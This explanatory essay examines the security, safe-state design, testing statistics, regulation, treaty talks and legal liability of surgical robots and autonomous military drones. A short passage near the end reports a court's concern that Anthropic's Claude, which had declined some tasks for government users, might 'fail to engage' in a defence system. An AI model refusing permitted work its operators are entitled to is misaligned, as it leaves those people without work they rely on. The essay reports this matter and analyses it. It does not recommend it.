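TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals. Security Affairs explains that they find their way with a built-in map and sensors, and use Wi-Fi to communicate with lifts, automatic doors and fire alarms. A central server controls them, so a flaw in the server can affect every TUG in the building.

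In late 2021 the security company Cynerio found five security flaws in the server software for Aethon's TUG robots during an audit for a healthcare provider. The worst had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and let someone without a password take control of the robots, according to The Hacker News (2022). Another let an outsider create administrator accounts. The US cybersecurity agency's notice, CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, lists full control of the robots' functions among the possible effects and all software versions before 24 as affected. Nobody is publicly known to have used the flaws to harm a patient.

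An intruder could cause harm without making a TUG hit anyone, because robots that blocked a corridor or stopped delivering medicines could delay treatment. The server should therefore check that each user has permission for each action, and the hospital should keep the server on a separate part of its network. But a TUG can't work in complete isolation, because it has to call lifts and open doors.

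Stryker, which makes the Mako surgical robot, suffered a much larger attack in March 2026. In a letter to hospitals, Stryker (2026) said an intruder had used the company's own device-management software to wipe its systems, disabling laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. The attack took ordering and shipping offline, and a group linked to Iran claimed responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stryker Shipping Still Down in Attack Claimed by Pro-Iran Group* (2026).

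There is no evidence that the attack affected any robot. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) described Mako as "fully safe to use", and SecurityBrief reported the company's explanation that Mako operates separately from the affected network. Both assurances come from Stryker, which had a strong interest in giving them, but the explanation is plausible.

Stryker acknowledged in its *Customer Updates* that some patients still had operations postponed because of delays in shipping their personalised implants. Isolating a robot prevents an intruder from moving its arms, but the hospital can't operate if the implant doesn't arrive.

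Military networks have a similar problem with shared control. The Unmanned Little Bird uses a standard that allows any compatible ground station to control any compatible aircraft. This is useful when one station breaks down, but it might also let an intruder in one station reach many aircraft. The HACMS team verified levels of authority that limit what each station can do, but these limits can't help if the intruder is in a station with full authority.

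### Choosing a safe state

A robot must respond when it detects an intruder or loses contact with its operator. For a surgical robot, stopping is often the obvious choice. The RAVEN II has brakes that hold the main joints of its arms if the power fails. But stopping leaves the robot in whatever position it was in, which may be dangerous to hold.

In some kidney operations, the surgeon clamps the artery that supplies the kidney and tries to release it within about half an hour. If the robot freezes with the clamp closed, the kidney may be damaged by the time anyone opens the clamp. If the robot opens the clamp automatically, the patient may bleed heavily from the cut. In a better safe state, the robot would keep its grip, stop all other movement and sound an alarm, and staff beside the patient would need a mechanical way to release the clamp. This is harder in remote surgery, where the surgeon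 may be in another city and the local staff may not know how to finish the operation.

A drone can't simply freeze, and each alternative has its own danger.

| When the link fails, the drone | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | Its owner may recover it | It may follow a false satellite position or lead the enemy to its operator |
| Lands at once | It can't fly any further off course | It may come down on people or in enemy hands |
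| Circles and waits | The link may recover | It will eventually run out of power |
| Continues its mission | Jamming can't stop it | Nobody can cancel an attack |

Designers can choose separate safe states for a drone's weapon and for the aircraft. A drone that loses contact could fly home with its weapon locked, so that a navigation error wouldn't also lead to an unauthorised attack. A loitering munition is harder to make safe because it is itself the weapon. It could disarm its warhead and crash in an area its operator chose beforehand, although someone might still be there.

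Intruders can also exploit safe states. If a robot stops whenever it detects anything suspicious, an intruder can stop it by behaving suspiciously, as the RAVEN II tests showed with the emergency stop. Ignoring every suspicious signal would be worse. A wired stop button beside the robot helps because staff can use it reliably and the robot doesn't have to accept stop commands from unknown senders over the network, but a remote drone has no such button.

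### The link that carries the human veto

Removing a drone's radio link would prevent anyone from taking it over by radio, but it would also prevent the operator from cancelling an attack when an ambulance arrives. Authentication reduces this conflict because the drone can reject an intruder's commands and still accept its operator's. Jamming blocks both sets of commands, so the operator again cannot cancel the attack.

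In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of each other's drones, often most heavily near the targets. Developers have responded with onboard targeting, in which a person selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone aimed at it after the link fails. Some drones, such as Russia's Lancet, reportedly have more autonomy than this.

Drones are less vulnerable to jamming if onboard software can finish an attack without an operator. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones shortly before they reach their targets. Those 60 are wasted if they need a working link until the end, but all 100 may reach their targets if the software can take over. However, if the software switches to the wrong object in 5% of cases, about three of the 60 drones will hit something nobody chose, and no operator can stop them.

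A person keeps much more of the decision when software follows a target they have already chosen than when it searches for its own. The change from one to the other may be small, since a drone that can recognise a truck well enough to follow it may need only a new instruction to look for trucks by itself. The buyer can't see this difference from the outside, and jamming gives armed forces a reason to make the change.

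Some drones in Ukraine avoid the choice by trailing a thin optical fibre back to the operator. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, so the operator can still see the drone's video and call off an attack. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. For longer flights, a commander could require approval just before the drone enters the jammed area and make that approval expire after a minute or two. This limits how much can change on the ground before the attack, but civilians could still walk into the street in that time.

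## Testing, approval and the law

Before a hospital or an army uses a robot, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and a long run of successful tests proves less than people tend to expect.

Suppose a robot fails on each trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which

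(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When n is large, this gives approximately

p = 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Ten surgical robots that each performed eight trial operations a day would take just over a year to complete them. If one trial failed, the manufacturer would need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim. Demonstrating AECL's estimate of a one in 100 billion chance of a Therac-25 error would have taken 300 billion trials without a failure.

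Even one failure in 10,000 operations may be too many, because a robot that performed a million operations would fail in about 100 of them.

### Why test results go out of date

The calculation holds only if the robot works in the same conditions as in the tests. Suppose a drone's software identifies vehicles in 30,000 trials without an error, but only 300 of those trials take place at dusk. The overall error rate is then unlikely to exceed 1 in 10,000, but the rate at dusk could be as high as 1 in 100. If the army uses the drone where half of its missions are at dusk, the overall rate could be about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the figure from the tests.

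Repeating a trial adds little evidence if the trials resemble each other. Flying past the same 30 trucks 1,000 times each provides about as much evidence as 30 independent trials, or somewhat more, but far less than 30,000.

A software update creates a different problem, because nobody has tested the new version. If the controller learned from data, retraining it to correct one error can change how it responds to unrelated situations. Engineers usually rerun the old tests, which shows that the new version still handles the problems they already knew about. They can also give both versions the same recorded data. If they choose the same action every time, much of the old evidence carries over. But a robot's actions affect what its camera sees next, so a recording can't show what would happen after the two versions first disagree. If 30,000 trials take a year and updates come out every month,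 each version will be replaced before its trials are finished.

A simulator can run 30,000 trials much faster than physical testing can, but the robot's failure rate in simulation may differ from its real one. Yee and colleagues' rabbit robot broke a movement limit in simulation but not in 15 sessions on a cadaver. However, 15 sessions without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 18%, so the cadaver rate could be almost as high as the 19% in the simulator.

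### How a surgical robot reaches the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as its official Agler (2026) explains in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. The class largely determines what a manufacturer has to show.

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate-risk devices similar to one already on sale | The device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |
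| De Novo | Moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on sale | General and special controls can manage its risks |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device itself is safe and effective |
| Humanitarian exemption | Conditions affecting fewer than 8,000 US patients a year | The probable benefit outweighs the risk |

The 510(k) route compares a device with an earlier product, which doesn't necessarily establish how often the new one fails. Each robot can also serve as the comparison for the next, so after several rounds a new robot may differ greatly from the first. Because the route relies on these comparisons, a robot can be sold without a clinical trial, and most of the surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' count had no accompanying clinical data.

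The route is easier to defend for a mechanical arm that a surgeon steers. Engineers can measure whether the new arm moves as accurately as the old one, and repeating a large trial for every small improvement would keep better tools from patients. The route is less suitable for software that decides where to cut, because two programs controlling identical arms can make very different decisions.

Adding autonomy can therefore change the approval route. Agler warns manufacturers that a Class II (moderate-risk) device may need premarket approval once it has autonomous functions. But the FDA has cleared at least one such device, Moon Surgical's Maestro, through the 510(k) route. Maestro moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in view, and a camera error can leave the surgeon unable to see but doesn't cut tissue.

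Agler's list of autonomy's new risks includes errors that take effect before anyone can interrupt them, failure to adapt to unusual anatomy, and doctors who defer to the machine when it is wrong. She recommends testing how people use the device, as well as bench, animal and clinical studies. Bench tests of the robot alone wouldn't show whether surgeons stop paying attention to it.

Medical software needs no FDA review if it advises a health professional, doesn't process medical images or signals from the body, and lets the professional check the basis of the advice independently. The AI Clinician would probably not be exempt, because patients with sepsis need doses urgently and Agler cites time-critical advice as an example of what the exemption doesn't cover.

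### Security duties and the draft guidance

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also design the device to be reasonably secure and provide updates, including urgent ones for flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must supply a list of the device's software components, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer can tell whether its robot uses that component.

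These duties apply when a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise a device, so they do little for old robots that hospitals already own. They also require a process for dealing with flaws, which is more realistic than requiring a robot to have none.

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what applications for surgical robots should include. The 50-page document covers subjects including delays between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, wireless links, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can meet the legal requirements in another way, but following it is usually the safest way to get clearance.

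Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its robotic surgery guidance, align the document with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Alignment is reasonable, since two sets of rules for the same radio link would add paperwork without protecting anyone. Weaker security requirements would be harder to justify, because researchers easily took over a surgical robot that accepted commands from anyone.

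The questions about animals and simulation matter more for autonomous robots than for steered ones. Animal experiments are realistic, but ethics and cost limit their number, while simulations can be run many times but may be unrealistic. A manufacturer that wants to claim a very low failure rate will need a way to combine the two, and the agency would have to decide how much weight to give each. SAGES, an American surgeons' society, argued in a 2025 white paper that regulators should examine high-risk technologies thoroughly without overburdening low-risk tools.

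The FDA put surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also scheduled a public workshop for 2–3 December and invited manufacturers, doctors and patients to discuss robots that act autonomously or follow a distant surgeon's commands (FDA, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026). No account of the discussions seems to be public yet. The agency said it aimed to deepen its own understanding, which suggests that detailed rules for autonomous surgery are still some way off.

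A robot that takes orders through a language model often comes from a company that didn't make the model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper notes that a model's developer may make changes that the device manufacturer didn't initiate, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Such a change to a hospital robot's model could invalidate every earlier test of how the robot responds to harmful orders.

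The paper asks whether model developers should be able to give the FDA confidential information about their models. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe, even though it may be unable to inspect the model. It could protect itself by buying the right to keep using one fixed version of the model, then testing any replacement before installing it.

### Recalls and checks after approval

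A study in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls. Manufacturers began 43% of these recalls within a year of the device's authorisation.

Such early recalls suggest that better testing might have found some of the problems before patients encountered them. But the 43% figure probably exaggerates how concentrated recalls are in the first year, because many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't yet have had a late recall. A recall also doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, since it may only correct a label or update software. Most AI devices are not robots, so the study doesn't give a failure rate for surgical robots.

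Checks after approval can find failures too rare to appear in trials. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in US hospitals. ECRI expects to recruit hospitals until March 2027. It will analyse 12 months of data, test some devices itself and publish the results. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and ECRI's chief executive said they were entering hospitals faster than anyone could measure how well they worked. ECRI benefits from the contract, but its chief executive's point is sound because different patients and ways of working can change a device's results.

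For surgical robots, such monitoring would need to count operations as well as failures, because the TruDi reports don't include the number of operations.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A revision that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Europe's existing medical-device rules apply in the meantime. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

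### Legal reviews of new weapons

No international agency licenses weapons the way the FDA authorises surgical robots. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each country that has joined to review its new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

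A legal reviewer first asks whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. That depends mainly on the person aiming if the weapon is a rifle, but on the software's error rates if the weapon chooses its own targets. The legal review of such a weapon therefore needs good test results.

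A review might find a drone lawful to use against tanks in an empty desert but unlawful to use in a city. That finding protects civilians only if commanders follow those limits. An update that let the drone recognise people would call for another review, but Article 36 doesn't specify how large a software change must be before a weapon counts as new. Governments don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't check the evidence.

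The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing, and further testing after changes to a system. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

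NDTV reported that the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is weaker than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. The flexible wording sensibly lets the Pentagon treat a missile defence system differently from a drone that hunts people, but it also makes violations difficult to prove. People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

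#### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and orders annual reviews of the directive. It also orders standard methods for testing military AI and keeps commanders responsible for lawful use. It leaves open whether the new version should keep the directive's requirement for human judgement.

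The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Whether the new policy will be stricter or looser is therefore unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the order could signal a major change. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties "lip service".

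#### Pressure to approve weapons faster

Other Pentagon orders also prioritize speed. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Officials are to issue temporary approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk.

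The armed services also may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule makes sense if conditions are the same, but someone has to judge whether an update or a new location is "material", and the rest of the memo gives that person reasons to avoid delay. Every refusal also requires a signed explanation, while approvals do not, which makes it easier to approve.

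There is a good case for urgency, because soldiers can die while waiting for a defence against drones. The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or authorise compromising public safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The risk is that armed forces will later apply the same fast process to weapons that attack people.

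Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in larger numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but it measures mistakes poorly. A unit usually knows whether its drone exploded, but it may never learn whether the people it killed were combatants. If those deaths count as successes, a weapon can appear to perform well in combat even if it is poor at distinguishing combatants from civilians.

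The command is still a proposal. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing. An organisation that exists to expand the use of robots would then help decide whether they were ready. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that later guidance had set near-term deadlines for the project.

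### The UN weapons conference

Countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, after all-night negotiations.

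The 128 member states agreed that government experts should spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or a set of political commitments that no country has a legal duty to follow. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference.

Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Russia's objections about procedure also caused several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

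Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. It already bans attacks on civilians, whatever weapon the attacker uses, and a new treaty might restrict a system that would hit its targets more accurately than a soldier. Armed forces may also worry that rivals would sign the treaty and cheat, since inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for approval.

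Supporters reply that a ban on attacking civilians offers little protection if nobody can predict what a weapon will attack. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. Existing law applies, but it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search by itself, how large an area it may cover or whether a person has to approve each target. Soldiers would find specific limits easier to follow, and governments would have more trouble excusing violations.

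Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026, so any treaty would now be at least two years late. The same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and the mandate gives opponents no new reason to change their position.

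In October 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. More states supported it than wanted binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because an instrument needn't be binding. Anews noted that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving treaty negotiations to the General Assembly, where one country can't veto them. Governments used separate negotiations to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the US and Russia didn't join either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind only the states that joined it, though it might discourage others from using the weapons.

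### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result in Geneva and called for a binding treaty. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with restrictions on how armed forces develop and use them. The ICRC has previously suggested limiting their targets, the time and area in which they operate, and their use near civilians.

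The ban on unpredictable weapons would mainly affect systems whose behaviour changes after testing. For example, a drone that kept learning during a war would soon behave differently from the way it did in its trials. Deciding how much uncertainty is too much is hard because no weapon is perfectly predictable. A treaty could require a minimum amount of testing in the conditions where the weapon will operate, but governments would have to share evidence that they now keep secret.

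The ban on targeting people is easier to support, because a camera often can't show whether someone may lawfully be attacked. The restrictions would still allow weapons that intercept missiles or attack tanks, so the proposal wouldn't remove the defences for which speed matters most.

A ban on robotic weapons that target people wouldn't protect everyone, because people travel in vehicles. If a drone misclassifies a family's trucks as a military convoy and attacks them, the ban wouldn't apply, because the drone was targeting vehicles. Limits on where and when a weapon may attack vehicles would help more. The ban would also be easy to evade secretly, since a software update could let an anti-vehicle drone attack people without changing how it looks.

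Nobody has published evidence of an autonomous weapon that can reliably tell civilians from combatants in battle. Some critics would say the proposal prevents machines from becoming better than soldiers at sparing civilians, which could be a real loss in the long run. Countries could amend a treaty if evidence of such a weapon appeared.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also limit what its customers do with its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of these uses, mass surveillance within the US and fully autonomous weapons, and said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons.

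After negotiations failed, Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a national security risk in the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

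The second ruling, in Washington, let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the decision. The rulings concern different laws, so the company's win in California didn't overturn the Washington ruling.

The appeals court relied heavily on Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into its model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already declined some tasks for government users. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

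The majority's worry is reasonable for missile defence, where an unexpected refusal could kill the people the weapon is supposed to protect. But it is also a reason not to put a general-purpose language model in such a weapon, because an army that can't predict when the model will refuse probably can't predict when it will wrongly agree either.

The Pentagon also argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. This is a strong argument against letting a supplier choose individual targets, but a weaker one against a supplier that states its conditions before the sale, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, the main US restriction on autonomous weapons, without a vote in Congress.

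A developer's refusal to let its model be used in a weapon is a weak safeguard because the weapon can use another company's model. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to buy from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions that can last up to a year.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or significantly modify it without official approval. This could improve safety by preventing developers from quietly changing a model after the Pentagon has tested it. However, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would also have to wait for approval to fix it.

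### Who answers for the harm

A patient injured in surgery can usually sue the surgeon, the hospital and the robot's manufacturer. The surgeon is liable for carelessness, such as ignoring an obvious warning. The hospital may be liable for poor training or maintenance, and the manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate instructions. When software contributes to a mistake, each can blame the others, and the patient may need expensive experts and the robot's records to prove what happened.

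In the US, a device's approval route also affects whether patients can sue its manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block them. If surgical robots need full approval instead of clearance as they become more autonomous, regulators will check them more thoroughly before use, but patients may have fewer ways to sue.

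Remote surgery adds possible defendants. In October 2026, a surgeon in Florida used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient about 56 km away, in an FDA-authorised study. The operation succeeded, and a full team was beside the patient. El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026), an opinion column about Chile's lack of rules for such operations, asks whether the surgeon, the local team, the clinic, the telecoms company or the manufacturer should be held responsible if something goes wrong. Hospitals can settle part of this by contract, but a contract between companies shouldn't leave the patient with no one to sue.

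The EU's revised product liability directive makes clear that software is a product. EU countries must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

People injured by a weapon have much less chance of getting compensation through a court. The attacking state is responsible under international law for violations by its forces, but an injured civilian usually can't enforce that responsibility. US law excludes claims arising from combat, and US courts often protect manufacturers that built equipment to government specifications. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the US agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when its navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

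Commanders and operators can face criminal charges, but prosecutors normally have to prove intent, knowledge or, in some legal systems, recklessness. An operator who reasonably believed a classifier's wrong label may have committed no crime. The developer who trained the classifier on bad data is further from the attack and even less likely to face charges.

| | Surgical robot in the US | Armed robot |
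|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A regulator separate from the manufacturer and the hospital | Usually the government that wants to use it |
| Where failures appear | Public FDA reports and recalls, though often with little detail | Often only in military records |
| Whom an injured person can sue | The surgeon, the hospital and often the manufacturer | Usually nobody, in practice |
| Who may be punished | A negligent doctor or a company that breaks the rules | A commander or operator, if a court can prove a crime |

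Arkin's design names a responsible commander before each mission, but this helps only if investigators can later compare what the commander knew with what the weapon did. A weapon could keep a protected record of its sensor data, its software version, the label it assigned and any human approval. Armed forces would resist publishing such records because an enemy could learn from them, but could give them to an investigator outside the chain of command. After a strike like the one in Minab, that investigator could establish whether an old database, a program or an order caused the failure, even if no court heard the case.
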